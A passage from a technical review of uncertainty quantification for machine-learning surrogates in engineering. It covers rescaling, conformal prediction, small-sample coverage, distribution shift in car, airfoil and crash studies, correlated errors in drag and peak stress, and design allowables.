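With both methods, the 90% intervals contain the solver's value for nine of the ten brackets. The root-mean-square standardised error is 1.00 for method A and 1.02 for method B. On these two measures, the methods are equally good.

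Method A gives bracket 10 the same error bar as bracket 1, although the error is 16 times as large. An engineer who could make only two more solver runs would have to guess which brackets to run. With method B, the engineer would choose brackets 9 and 10, which do have the largest errors. Method A's error bar for bracket 10 misses by 10 MPa, while method B's error bar for bracket 7 misses by less than 1 MPa.

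The two methods differ on the other measures. Method B has a rank correlation of 0.93, while for method A there is nothing to rank. Method B also has a better log density score (3.46 against 4.01) and slightly smaller error bars on average (11.5 MPa against 13.4). But ten brackets are far too few for a real test, because nine hits out of ten are compatible with a true coverage anywhere from 55% to 99.7%.

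### A comparison on ship loads and waves

Guth, Mojahed and Sapsis (2023), in *Evaluation of machine learning architectures on the quantification of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties*, judged several methods by two histograms. One showed the standardised errors on held-out data, which should have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 but need not form a bell curve. The other showed the widths of the error bars, as a measure of each method's confidence. Both are needed because a method can give narrow error bars that understate its errors, or wide ones that correctly reflect very inaccurate predictions.

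The first dataset came from simulations of a ship's hull bending in heavy seas. The largest version described each stretch of waves by ten numbers and had 2,000 training runs and 1,000 held-out runs. The simulation added random waves before each stretch, so the same ten numbers could lead to different loads. The second dataset came from a deterministic model of deep-water waves that occasionally produces extreme waves. Its largest version had 20 inputs, 10,000 training runs and 90,000 held-out runs.

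On the ship data, Gaussian processes were well calibrated, as were ensembles and dropout networks with an added variance output. A plain ensemble of eight networks and a Bayesian network both underestimated their errors. This is expected for the plain ensemble, since the spread of its networks' predictions does not measure the randomness of the sea.

On the wave data, the Gaussian process did well with 4 inputs but became inaccurate with 20. Its error bars grew with its errors, so it remained well calibrated. The networks were more accurate than the Gaussian process with 20 inputs. Dropout had the smallest error bars, but they were too small where its errors were largest, which is where understating uncertainty is most dangerous for safety decisions.

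On the ship data, the error bars were too small at a dropout rate of 25% and too large at 75%, while 50% worked well. The journal version, *Quality measures for the evaluation of machine learning architectures* (2024), recommends Gaussian processes for problems with few effective dimensions and 50% dropout for the rest. The later comparison by Lawal and colleagues did not support this as a general rule, and a dropout rate that suits one network may not suit another. The histograms are still useful because they show an engineer whether the error bars are too small, too large or about right.

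### Rescaling

If the error bars have the wrong size, the simplest correction is to multiply all of them by one factor $c$. The factor that gives the best log density score on the held-out runs satisfies

$$c^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{s_i-\hat s_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

so $c$ is the root-mean-square standardised error. Suppose an ensemble gives error bars of about 3 MPa, and the standardised errors have a root mean square of 4. The engineer multiplies every error bar by 4, which makes them about 12 MPa.

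Rescaling needs no retraining, but it cannot improve the ranking of predictions by uncertainty. Method A's error bars, for example, would all still be the same size. The scaling factor $c$ is also uncertain. With bell-shaped errors, its relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{2N}$ for $N$ held-out runs, or 16% for 20 runs and 5% for 200. An independent test of the rescaled error bars needs runs that were not used to choose $c$.

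An engineer who turns a rescaled standard deviation into a 95% interval still assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. *Surrogate Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model Orchestrated Workflow* (2026), which concerns a surrogate that predicts the injuries a car would cause to a pedestrian, notes that this assumption can fail because contact between the car and the test dummy parts is strongly nonlinear.

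### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the bell curve with counting. Its most common form, split conformal prediction, has five steps:

1. Set aside $n$ solver runs at random and train the surrogate on the rest.
2. Compute the surrogate's absolute error on each of the $n$ runs.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose the error in position $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error $q$.
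5. For a new design, report the interval $\hat s \pm q$.

For the ten brackets in the table and a 90% interval, $k$ is $0.9\times 11=9.9$, rounded up to 10. The interval for every new bracket is therefore ±32 MPa, the largest of the ten errors. An interval of ±20 MPa, the ninth-smallest error, contains nine of the ten known values, but its coverage for a new bracket is only 9/11, or 82%.

The reason is a simple argument about order. If the new bracket comes from the same population as the ten held-out ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the combined sorted list. It is no larger than the ninth known error in 9 cases out of 11. In general, if no two errors are equal,

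$$P\left(s_{\text{new}} \in [\hat s-q,\ \hat s+q]\right)=\frac{k}{n+1}$$

which lies between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give several proofs. The result holds for any surrogate and any shape of error distribution. A poor surrogate simply gets wide intervals.

The guarantee's main condition is exchangeability, which means that reordering the held-out cases and the new case must not change their joint probability. Independent random draws from one population meet this condition. It fails for a bracket with a 12 mm hole if all the held-out brackets had holes of 3 to 8 mm, and for a bracket that an optimiser picked for its low predicted stress.

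The pedestrian study shows how easily this condition can fail in practice. It uses 95% conformal intervals to find designs close to the injury limits, then checks those designs with a full crash simulation. But the same surrogate also guides the design search, so the selected designs are not random draws. The guarantee does not strictly cover them, so the actual safeguard is the full simulation.

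The basic method gives every design an interval of the same width, like method A. A common variant divides each held-out error by its error bar before sorting and then uses the interval $\hat s \pm q\,\sigma$. With method B's error bars, the largest ratio is 1.8, for bracket 7, so the 90% interval is ±3.6 MPa for a bracket like number 1 and ±72 MPa for one like number 10. The guarantee is the same, but how well the widths follow the errors depends entirely on the original error bars. *AK-MCS-C2* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to failure probabilities, calls it a central challenge to produce intervals that widen where the surrogate is less accurate.

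For safety, a one-sided bound is often more useful than a two-sided interval. Overpredicting stress wastes material, but underpredicting it may lead to a failure, and all the misses of a 95% interval could be underpredictions. An engineer can instead sort the signed errors and bound the underprediction alone. Among the ten brackets, the largest underprediction is 20 MPa, so the 90% upper bound on the stress is $\hat s+20$. This bound is lower than the upper end of the two-sided interval because the 32 MPa error was an overprediction.

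### What 19 held-out runs can support

A 95% interval from 19 held-out runs is set by the $k$-th smallest error, where $k = 0.95\times 20 = 19$, so the largest error sets the interval. With 18 runs, $0.95\times 19 = 18.05$ rounds up to $k = 19$, but there are only 18 errors, so no finite interval has the 95% guarantee.

The average coverage with 19 runs is exactly 95%, but this is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the engineer might have drawn. The engineer has only one set. If its largest error happens to be small, the interval will be too narrow for every later design. True coverage here means the share of all designs in the population that the finished interval would cover. It falls below 90% when all 19 held-out errors are among the smallest 90% of the errors that the surrogate makes, and the probability of that is

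$$0.9^{19}\approx 0.135$$

About one calibration in seven therefore gives a "95%" interval with a true coverage below 90%. One in twenty gives less than about 85%. For other sizes, the true coverage $C$ follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions:

$$C\sim\text{Beta}(k,\ n+1-k)$$

The average coverage is exactly 95% in every row of this table:

| Held-out runs | Error that sets the 95% interval | Chance of true coverage below 90% |
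|---|---|---|
| 19 | Largest | 13.5% |
| 59 | Third largest | 5.7% |
| 99 | Fifth largest | 2.5% |
| 199 | Tenth largest | 0.4% |

Vladimir Vovk, a founder of conformal prediction, proved in 2012 that with $n$ runs, the chance that coverage falls more than $\gamma$ below its target is at most $e^{-2n\gamma^2}$. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) discusses this general bound. For 19 runs and $\gamma=0.05$, the bound is 91% but the exact chance is 13.5%, so the bound is of little use with so few runs.

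Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues use the exact distribution instead. The engineer chooses a minimum acceptable coverage $C_{\min}$ and a confidence level, such as 95%, and looks for the smallest $k$ for which

$$P(C\ge C_{\min})\ge 0.95$$

The coverage statement now applies to the one interval the engineer has, rather than to an average over hypothetical intervals. The new rule was tested in 10,000 simulations, each of which drew errors from a bell curve, built an interval, and calculated its true coverage. With 100 held-out runs and a target of 90%, about 46% of the ordinary conformal intervals had a true coverage below 90%, and about 10% were below 86%. With the new rule, about 95% or more of the intervals reach the minimum coverage. With 1,000 held-out runs, the ordinary intervals stayed much closer to the target.

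The rule makes the intervals wider. For 100 runs and a minimum coverage of 90%, it selects the 96th smallest error instead of the 91st, which widens the interval by about 19% if the errors follow a bell curve. For 1,000 runs, the interval is about 5% wider. An engineer who finds the intervals too wide can accept a lower minimum coverage or a lower confidence level.

No rule for setting error bars can make up for too few runs. With 19 runs, even using the largest observed error as the error bar does not guarantee 90% coverage with 95% confidence. That takes at least 29 runs, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05, and guaranteeing 95% coverage at the same confidence takes 59. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction by Reweighting Nonconformity Score* (2023) traces guarantees of this kind to Wilks in 1941 and Wald in 1943. Zwart's *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) develops a similar correction for binary classifiers.

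The simulated experiments confirm the arithmetic, but they draw the held-out errors and the new errors from the same distribution, so they do not test real designs that come from a different one. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues expect the condition to hold less well in practice than hoped, and they recommend checking coverage on separate test data.

### Conformal intervals without splitting the data

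When a solver run takes hours, holding back half of the runs can make the surrogate much worse. Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret (2026), in *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions*, tested two alternatives that use every run for training. In Jackknife+, the engineer leaves out one run at a time, refits the surrogate and records its error on that run. In full conformal prediction, the engineer tries possible values for the new design's stress, refits the surrogate with each one included, and keeps a value in the interval if its error does not stand out from the others.

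They compared both methods with the bootstrap, which refits the surrogate on random resamples of the runs and uses the spread of the predictions. The tests used polynomial surrogates for two standard formulas, one with 3 inputs and one with 8. They trained each surrogate on 40 or 200 runs and repeated every test 100 times on 1,000 new points.

| Method | Coverage | Rank correlation between interval width and actual error |
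|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Often well below target | Positive |
| Jackknife+ | At or near target | Close to zero |
| Full conformal | At or near target | Positive, but often weaker than for the bootstrap |

Bootstrap intervals are too narrow, but they help identify bad predictions. Jackknife+ has the right coverage but gives almost no information about which predictions are bad. Hatstatt and colleagues recommend full conformal prediction for risk-critical models. It took up to seven seconds to compute 1,000 intervals on a laptop, compared with about one second for Jackknife+. That is negligible next to a solver run, but the method requires many refits, which would be impractical for a large neural network.

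They also found that average coverage fell below the target when they chose the polynomial's terms once, using all the runs, and then refitted only the coefficients. This shortcut breaks the guarantee because the original runs influenced the choice of terms but the new design did not, so the method no longer treats all cases alike.

### Coverage for the design at hand

These guarantees all apply to an average over designs. Suppose 5% of brackets combine a thin plate with a large hole. If the intervals contain the solver's value for 99% of the other brackets but only 19% of these, the overall coverage is still 95%. The relevant coverage for an engineer approving a bracket of this kind is 19%.

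Statisticians call the average version marginal coverage and the version for a particular input $x$ conditional coverage:

$$P(s\in \text{interval})\ge 1-\alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(s\in \text{interval}\mid x)\ge 1-\alpha \ \text{ for every } x$$

A deterministic solver gives one value for a given bracket, so an interval, once computed, either contains that value or misses it. The practical question is therefore how often the intervals contain the solver's value across a narrow group of similar brackets.

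The difference matters for safety because the designs that need a careful decision are rarely typical. They lie close to a limit, or an optimiser has pushed them towards the edge of the data. Good coverage on other designs does not compensate for an error bar that misses the true value on one of these.

No method can guarantee useful conditional coverage from a finite number of runs without further assumptions. No held-out bracket has exactly the same thickness, load and radius as the new one, so the held-out runs give no information about the new bracket's error unless the engineer assumes that similar brackets have similar errors.

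*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) proves a weaker guarantee that, for any fraction $\delta$, at least a share $1-\delta$ of inputs have coverage of at least $1-\alpha/\delta$. For 95% intervals and $\delta=0.1$, at least 90% of designs have at least 50% coverage. This holds because if more than 10% of designs had a miss rate above 50%, the average miss rate would exceed 5%. The bound gives no guarantee for the remaining 10% of designs, which could include all those near the limit state.

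Colombo also derives a tighter bound for cases where coverage varies little between inputs. On measurements of noise from wing sections, four conformal methods had estimated coverage variances between 0.012 and 0.015. A variance of 0.013 would raise the 50% to about 61%, ignoring errors in the estimate. But for a dataset of this size, Colombo estimated local coverage from only about five neighbouring cases. Chance alone would then produce a variance of about 0.01, even if the true coverage were 95% everywhere. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) stresses that users need to know how far a method is from conditional coverage. Measuring this takes a lot of data.

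One compromise is to calibrate separately for groups of similar designs. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues intend this for aircraft, where errors differ between regions of the structure and some regions have few data. However, small groups bring back the problem of small samples. If an engineer divides 190 held-out brackets into ten groups of 19, there is about a 77% chance that at least one group's 95% interval has a true coverage below 90%.

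A limited budget is probably better spent on one group, the designs whose predicted stress is close to the allowable. The largest error among 59 random runs from that group gives an interval with at least 95% coverage at 95% confidence, as long as the design under review comes from the same population as those runs.

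## Whether error bars hold on unfamiliar designs and derived quantities

Checks on held-out runs show whether error bars are accurate for designs like those in the training data. But engineers also use surrogates for new kinds of design, and they usually need a single number, such as drag or peak stress, computed from a whole field of predictions. Error bars that pass every check on familiar designs can still be wrong for new designs and for these computed numbers.

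In August 2026, Tangsali and colleagues published a detailed comparison of a Gaussian process on learned features, concrete dropout and an ensemble of five networks, tested on cars, airfoils and crashes. All five authors work at NVIDIA, which develops PhysicsNeMo, the software framework they used to build all three methods. NVIDIA benefits if engineers trust machine-learning surrogates, though many of the results are unfavourable.

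| Dataset | Predicted field | Training cases | Familiar test cases | Unfamiliar test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivAerStar | Air pressure and friction on a car's surface | 3,252 fastbacks | 100 fastbacks | 100 notchbacks and 100 estates |
| AirFRANS | Air velocity, pressure and turbulence around an airfoil | 645 flows at angles of −2.5° to 12.5° | 159 flows in the same range | 196 flows up to 2.5° outside the range |
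| Crash | Displacement of a car body over 125 ms | 135 runs with 33 sheet thicknesses varied by up to 20% | 7 runs | None |

Only the car study included the ensemble. The researchers chose the rescaling factors using 100 additional fastbacks, the 159 familiar airfoil flows and eight additional crash runs.

### Cars with a familiar and an unfamiliar shape

A fastback's roof slopes down to the tail in one line. A notchback has a separate boot, which is a fairly small change, while an estate's roof runs to the back of the car and ends abruptly. The separation score in this table is the chance that a randomly chosen car of the new type has a larger average error bar than a randomly chosen fastback, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

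| Result | Gaussian process | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of raw 95% intervals, fastbacks | 90.0% | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Rescaling factors | 1.2 to 1.4 | 3.6 to 5.0 | 2.6 to 3.4 |
| Coverage after rescaling, fastbacks | 94.9% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| Coverage after rescaling, notchbacks | 92.7% | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| Coverage after rescaling, estates | 91.1% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| Separation score, notchbacks | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
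| Separation score, estates | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Increase in pressure error, fastbacks to estates | 24% | 18% | 35% |
| Increase in pressure error bar, fastbacks to estates | 4% | 3% | 11% |

The Gaussian process had a large lead before rescaling, but little of it came from measuring distance to the training data. The distance-based part of its error bar was only about a tenth of the total standard deviation. Most of the rest came from a small extra network that learned the typical size of the remaining errors. Dropout and the ensemble had no such output, so the comparison before rescaling was uneven.

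Rescaling, which removed the difference on fastbacks, has also worked on concrete structures. In *Bayesian Surrogates for Risk-Aware Pre-Assessment of Aging Bridge Portfolios*, Kuhn, Bischof and colleagues (2025) trained Bayesian networks on about 11,000 nonlinear finite-element analyses of concrete frame bridges. The networks predicted the ratio of resistance to demand, and their raw intervals were too narrow. The researchers multiplied the error bars by 1.3 for the reinforcing steel in bending, 1.7 for the concrete in bending and 2.8 for shear, which made the intervals slightly too wide on held-out bridges. Shear needed the largest correction, probably because abrupt local effects govern it. The held-out bridges came from the same population as the training set, so the study did not test the correction on a new type of bridge.

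None of the three methods could tell the unfamiliar notchbacks from familiar cars. The pressure error was only 4% to 5% larger on notchbacks than on fastbacks, so an accurate error bar would hardly have changed, which makes this failure less serious than it seems. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a related argument about classifiers, that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. An engineer therefore needs different measurements to tell whether a design is new and to estimate how wrong the prediction may be.

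Estates were a harder test. The ensemble separated them from fastbacks fairly well, but its error bars grew much less than its errors. Tangsali and colleagues measure this with a growth ratio:

$$\text{growth ratio}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}/\sigma_{\text{familiar}}}{\text{error}_{\text{new}}/\text{error}_{\text{familiar}}}$$

For the ensemble, this ratio is $1.108/1.346$, or 0.82. For the other two methods, it is 0.84 and 0.87. Rescaling cannot improve the ratio, because it multiplies the error bars for familiar and new cars by the same factor.

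Coverage on estates nevertheless stayed between 91% and 95%, partly because it averages over pressure and three components of friction. The ensemble's relative error in pressure rose by about 35%, but its errors in the friction components rose by only 5% to 13%. An engineer interested mainly in pressure should expect coverage below this average.

### Airfoils beyond the trained angles

The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the airfoil. At familiar angles, the raw error bars were about right. The root-mean-square standardised error, which compares errors with their error bars and should be 1, was 1.09 for the Gaussian process and 1.18 for dropout. The researchers then rescaled the error bars and applied the same scaling factors to flows at angles no more than 2.5 degrees outside the training range. There, the standardised error rose to 4.66 for the Gaussian process and 2.05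 for dropout, so the intervals were far too narrow.

Error bars transfer more easily when predictions are already poor on familiar cases, so dropout's lower figure doesn't make it the better surrogate. Its average relative error was 18% on familiar flows and 19% on unfamiliar ones, while the Gaussian process's error rose from 8.5% to 15%.

The shortfall was also uneven. The growth ratio for the Gaussian process was 0.70, so its average error bar lagged about 30% behind its errors. If the shortfall had been uniform, the standardised error would have been about $1/0.70 = 1.4$. The observed value of 4.66 implies that some large errors coincided with very small error bars.

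The methods still provided a warning. The separation score was 0.85 for the Gaussian process, 0.77 for dropout, and 0.91 for the part of the Gaussian process's error bar that depends on distance to the training data. This part contributed little to coverage on cars but was the best signal of an unfamiliar angle. An engineer could have taken it as a reason to run the solver, even though the interval greatly understated the error.

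### Two crash runs without a warning

The crash study involved no distribution shift, since all seven held-out designs had sheet thicknesses within the training range. Engineers needed to know how far 185 points around the driver and passenger would move. The typical error was about 60 mm for the Gaussian process and 31 mm for dropout. After rescaling, the 95% intervals had 93% and 98% coverage, respectively, which appears successful.

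In two of the seven runs, however, the structure's rebound dominated the response. The Gaussian process's errors were 3.54 times as large on those runs as on the other five, but its error bars were about the same width (0.99 times as wide before rescaling and 1.00 times after). Dropout's errors were 1.77 times as large on those two runs, but its rescaled error bars were 17% narrower.

A plausible explanation is that a small change in thickness can switch a crash from one pattern of deformation to another. The new design is then close to the training runs in thickness but not in behaviour, so a method that estimates uncertainty from the inputs is unlikely to widen the interval much, and a check for unfamiliar inputs would miss the problem too.

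Seven runs are too few to show how common this is. Two out of seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 71%. The factor of 3.54 partly reflects selection, because the two worst runs in any group of seven have larger errors than the others. If the two hardest runs had received the two widest error bars, that would also have been weak evidence, since it would happen by chance one time in 21. The coverage figures pool more than 32,000 displacements, but these come from the same seven crashes and are strongly related.

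The runs are only one example, but that is enough to show that error bars can have good overall coverage and still fail to account for the hardest designs. Chavare found something similar in a bumper-beam study, where the networks in an ensemble gave nearly the same wrong answer.

### From a field to drag or peak stress

A surrogate may predict the pressure at 100,000 points on a car, each with its own error bar. Drag is a weighted sum over those points, so its error bar also depends on how the errors at different points are correlated, which the pointwise error bars do not show.

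Take a surface with only two cells. Each contributes a force to the drag, and each predicted force has a standard deviation of 3 N. The variance of the total is

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2=\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors. If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and the standard deviation of the total is $\sqrt{9+9}$, or 4.2 N. If they are fully correlated, $\rho$ is 1 and the standard deviation is 6 N. If one cell's error is always the exact opposite of the other's, the errors cancel and the total is exact.

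With two cells, assuming independence understates the error by at most a factor of 1.4. With many cells, the factor can be enormous. For $n$ equal cells with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the true standard deviation exceeds the independent one by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

For 100,000 cells, an average correlation of 0.004 gives a factor of 20. Comparing a few points would not reveal such a weak correlation.

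Tangsali and colleagues calculated the drag uncertainty of 300 cars in two ways. They first combined the pointwise variances as if all errors were independent. They then computed drag separately from each network's complete field and took the spread of the results. The second method gave standard deviations 15 to 22 times as large as the first for the ensemble, depending on the body style, but only about 1.1 times as large for dropout. Their implementation of the Gaussian process provides pointwise variances but no complete sample fields, so they could not make the second calculation for it.

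The factor of 1.1 describes how the dropout samples differ from one another. The surrogate's actual errors may be related quite differently, so the factor does not show that independence is a safe assumption for dropout. The ensemble's larger error bar may also be wrong, because it does not include errors that all five networks share. In the car study, the link between drag uncertainty and actual drag error was too inconsistent to rank the methods.

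The same arithmetic explains why a more accurate field prediction can give a less accurate drag value. Errors of +3 N and −3 N in two cells cancel, while errors of +1 N and +1 N add up to 2 N. *Towards a Foundation-Model Paradigm for Aerodynamic Prediction in Three-dimensional Design* (2026) reports this effect on wings. It also finds that errors near the wing root count for more than errors near the tip.

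Positive correlation between errors makes a sum more uncertain, but it makes peak stress less likely to exceed a given limit. Suppose the surrogate predicts 250 MPa at two points beside the bracket's hole, each with an error bar of 20 MPa. If the errors are fully correlated, the chance that the higher of the two stresses exceeds 290 MPa is 2.3%. If they are independent, it is 4.5%, because either point could exceed the limit. With ten independent points, it is 21%. The error bar at the predicted peak doesn't account for the possibility that the real peak is somewhere else.

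Some structural surrogates predict displacements, and software computes stress from them. Stress depends on the difference between neighbouring displacements, so a small error in displacement can cause a large error in stress. The table compares the three cases. The second row assumes steel with a stiffness of 200,000 MPa and two points 1 mm apart, and all the numbers are invented.

| Quantity computed from two points | Error bar at each point | Result if errors are independent | Result if errors are fully correlated |
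|---|---|---|---|
| Drag, from the sum of two forces | 3 N | Error bar of 4.2 N | Error bar of 6 N |
| Stress, from the difference of two displacements | 0.001 mm | Error bar of 283 MPa | No error |
| Peak stress, from the higher of two stresses | 20 MPa | 4.5% chance of exceeding 290 MPa | 2.3% chance of exceeding 290 MPa |

No single assumption about correlation is cautious in all three rows. *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates* computes heating from the slope of the temperature at a vehicle's wall, which raises the problem in the second row.

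Conformal intervals calibrated point by point have the same problem. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) reports 89.1% coverage against a target of 90%, but warns that this holds for individual locations and not for the whole field at once. If errors at 20 critical points were independent, their 95% intervals would all contain the true values only 36% of the time.

The simplest remedy is to calibrate the error bar on the final number directly. The engineer computes the peak stress from each held-out field, compares it with the solver's peak stress, and builds the interval from those errors, which already reflect the correlations. If several numbers matter together, the engineer can use the largest standardised error among them. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari, 2025)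 used this method for 14 outputs, and the joint 95% intervals contained all 14 values in 94.7% of familiar cases. The method requires the engineer to choose the quantities in advance, and it does not protect against a shift.

### Other tests on unfamiliar cases

Results from other fields follow roughly the same pattern as those for cars and airfoils. Coverage usually drops slightly under a mild shift and can collapse when the surrogate has to extrapolate.

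*Uncertainty-aware damage identification in short-span bridges via physics-informed variational autoencoder* (Fernandez-Navamuel, Omella and colleagues, 2026) uses a bridge's vibrations to estimate where it has lost stiffness. The method was tested on a simulated bridge, using a finer finite-element mesh for testing than for training. Its uncertainty estimates closely matched exact ones computed by random sampling. The method calculates the bridge's vibration modes exactly, which may have helped because that part does not have to extrapolate. But a finer mesh is only a slight change, and real sensors and weather could cause larger errors.

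For the glider wings, Fath Lipaei and colleagues set aside some deliberately different cases. The average error on these was 2.7 times that on familiar cases, but joint coverage was still 91.1% after calibration that accounted for distance from the training data. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) applied a five-member ensemble to SPARC, a different fusion machine from the earlier Alcator C-Mod. Its 95% intervals had 88.7% coverage. The researchers allowed for the small ensemble by using 2.78 standard deviations instead of 1.96, so the usual intervals would have had lower coverage.

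Lawal and colleagues found much larger losses. Their severe tests included predicting the strength of concrete older than 28 days from younger specimens, and the resistance of a yacht hull at higher speeds than in the training data. The 11 methods averaged 46% coverage across the five datasets that required extrapolation, and 81% on two others where the inputs looked familiar but the conditions had changed.

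How much the predictions deteriorated mattered more than the choice of method. The typical error grew 3.6-fold for concrete and 70-fold for the yacht. Every method based on decision trees had 0% coverage on the yacht. These methods predict a constant beyond the range of the training data, and their intervals stay constant too. In a test on building heating, two of them predicted 22.8 kWh per square metre for a glazing level above the training range, the same as for the highest level within it. The actual average was 25.4.

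Materials research offers the clearest case of error bars shrinking when they should grow. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) examines networks trained to predict the energy of carbon atoms from their positions, a type of model engineers use to simulate the properties of materials. The researchers built four kinds of ensemble, each with 100 members, and tested them on graphene, graphite and diamond compressed and stretched beyond the range of the training data.

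The spread of the predictions rose at first, though more slowly than the error. Further from the data, it levelled off or even fell while the error kept growing. This happened in all four kinds of ensemble, and a network with a different structure behaved similarly. One possible cause is that the networks' internal signals reach their maximum far from the data, so all members make similar predictions. The researchers found only partial support for this explanation, because the signals were also at their maximum in some familiar cases. They did not rescale the error bars, but multiplying them by a constant would not have stopped them from shrinking as the error grew.

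Some of the evidence from materials is favorable. Vinchurkar, Abdelmaqsoud and Kitchin (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks with Shallow Ensembles*, often found higher uncertainty for classes of molecules and materials that were missing from the training data. Tan (2025), in *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, tested 12 networks on 1,375 prediction tasks with unfamiliar materials and found that none was best throughout. In *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026), a model of how materials respond to stretching stayed close to the true curve beyond the largest strain in its training data. But its intervals mainly reflect scatter in the material, not uncertainty in the model itself, so the good result may come more from an accurate curve than from a suitable error bar.

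### Do error bars give false assurance?

These results support a serious objection to requiring error bars. Error bars work on familiar designs, but there the average test error already gives the engineer a reasonable idea of the accuracy. They are often too narrow on unfamiliar designs, where the average test error is no longer a guide. An engineer who sees a small error bar may then skip a solver run that they would have done if they had seen only the prediction. Kurniawan and colleagues recommend treating the uncertainty estimates of neural networks with scepticism in high-stakes uses and in extrapolation.

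Suppose the surrogate predicts 250 MPa for an unusual bracket design with an error bar of 5 MPa, but the real standard deviation is 4.66 times as large, as with the airfoils. The engineer would calculate a failure probability of 0.0008, when the correct figure is about 0.036.

Leaving out the error bar would not improve the calculation, since treating the surrogate as exact gives 0.0004. But a narrow error bar is worse than none if it leads the engineer to skip a solver run they would otherwise have done. If the engineer would have trusted the bare number anyway, the narrow error bar is slightly better than none. Benchmarks do not measure which case is more common.

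One reply is that engineers can still use error bars of the wrong size to choose which predictions to check with the solver. In the severe tests by Lawal and colleagues, the ensemble's intervals were too narrow, but the median rank correlation between their widths and the ensemble's errors was 0.65. In the fusion study's test set, the average error was 3.1 per second for the quarter of cases with the smallest uncertainty and 18.3 per second for the quarter with the largest.

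This reply is only partly convincing. Rankings also fail when uncertainty falls with distance, as with the carbon atoms, or does not reflect the hard cases, as in the crash study. The favourable rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.73 that Tangsali and colleagues report for cars compare locations on the same car, so they help an engineer see where a prediction is doubtful but not which car to simulate. When the researchers ranked whole cars by uncertainty and removed the most uncertain ones, the error among the rest fell only modestly.

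Engineers can test error bars on unfamiliar designs by deliberately leaving some designs out of the training data. For the bracket, an engineer could train only on plates at least 4 mm thick, then count how many intervals contain the solver's value for thinner plates. If coverage is 60%, the engineer learns before anyone relies on the intervals that they are unsuitable for plates thinner than any in the training data. All runs of one bracket shape should stay on the same side of the split. When Lawal and colleagues let data from the same jet engines appear in both training and calibration, coverage on new engines fell by up to 6 percentage points.

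The glider study went further and tested designs chosen by an optimiser. The search could use only wings close enough to the training data, and it scored them by the unfavourable end of their intervals. Fath Lipaei and colleagues settled on 20 wings before running the solver for each at three speeds. The joint intervals contained all the solver's values in 58 of the 60 runs, and all 60 met the design requirements. This is encouraging evidence that error bars can stay reliable for optimised designs, but it doesn't show whether they would without the limit on distance from the training data.

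Testing error bars on a planned shift shows only how they hold up under similar shifts. Even after rescaling on familiar cases, the Gaussian process's error bars had to be widened by a factor of about 1.3 for estates and 4.7 for the airfoils. No test on familiar data would have revealed either factor. Lawal and colleagues also found that choosing model settings on familiar data did not consistently improve extrapolation.

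One conformal method in their study instead gives an infinitely wide interval when the calibration data are too unlike the new case. It did so for 98% of the cases that required extrapolation, which is the right response but leaves the engineer without a prediction. Among the few older concrete specimens with finite intervals, coverage was only 67%.

Some changes don't show up in the inputs. An air-quality sensor in the same study kept reporting values within its usual range in winter, but the relationship between those values and the true pollution had changed. The Gaussian process's coverage stayed between 69% and 74% from December to March. A surrogate fitted to strength tests could fail in the same way if a supplier changed the steel without changing any recorded property, and only new measurements would reveal the problem.

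The objection therefore holds against approving an unfamiliar design based on an error bar alone. It is much weaker against a requirement to test the error bars under the expected shift, because such a test can expose a misleading error bar before an engineer uses it.

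## Why materials engineering needs a distribution and not a mean

A limit-state calculation needs a capacity as well as a demand, and in materials engineering the learned model often supplies the capacity. For example, it may predict an alloy's strength from its composition and heat treatment. Two bars of the same steel break at slightly different loads, whereas a deterministic solver returns the same output for the same input. An alloy's strength is therefore a distribution, and a safe design depends on the low end of it.

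### Design allowables

Engineers describe the weak end of the strength distribution with an allowable, a strength that nearly all of the material reaches. At least 99% of the material reaches the A-basis value, and at least 90% reaches the B-basis value, both with 95% confidence. The confidence level accounts for the chance that the tested specimens are unrepresentative. If many laboratories each tested their own specimens of one alloy and calculated a B-basis value, about 95% of them would get a value that at least 90% of the material reaches.

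If strengths follow a bell curve, an engineer who has tested $n$ specimens with average $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$ sets the allowable at

$$\bar x - k\,s, \qquad k=\frac{t_{0.95}\left(n-1,\ z\sqrt{n}\right)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

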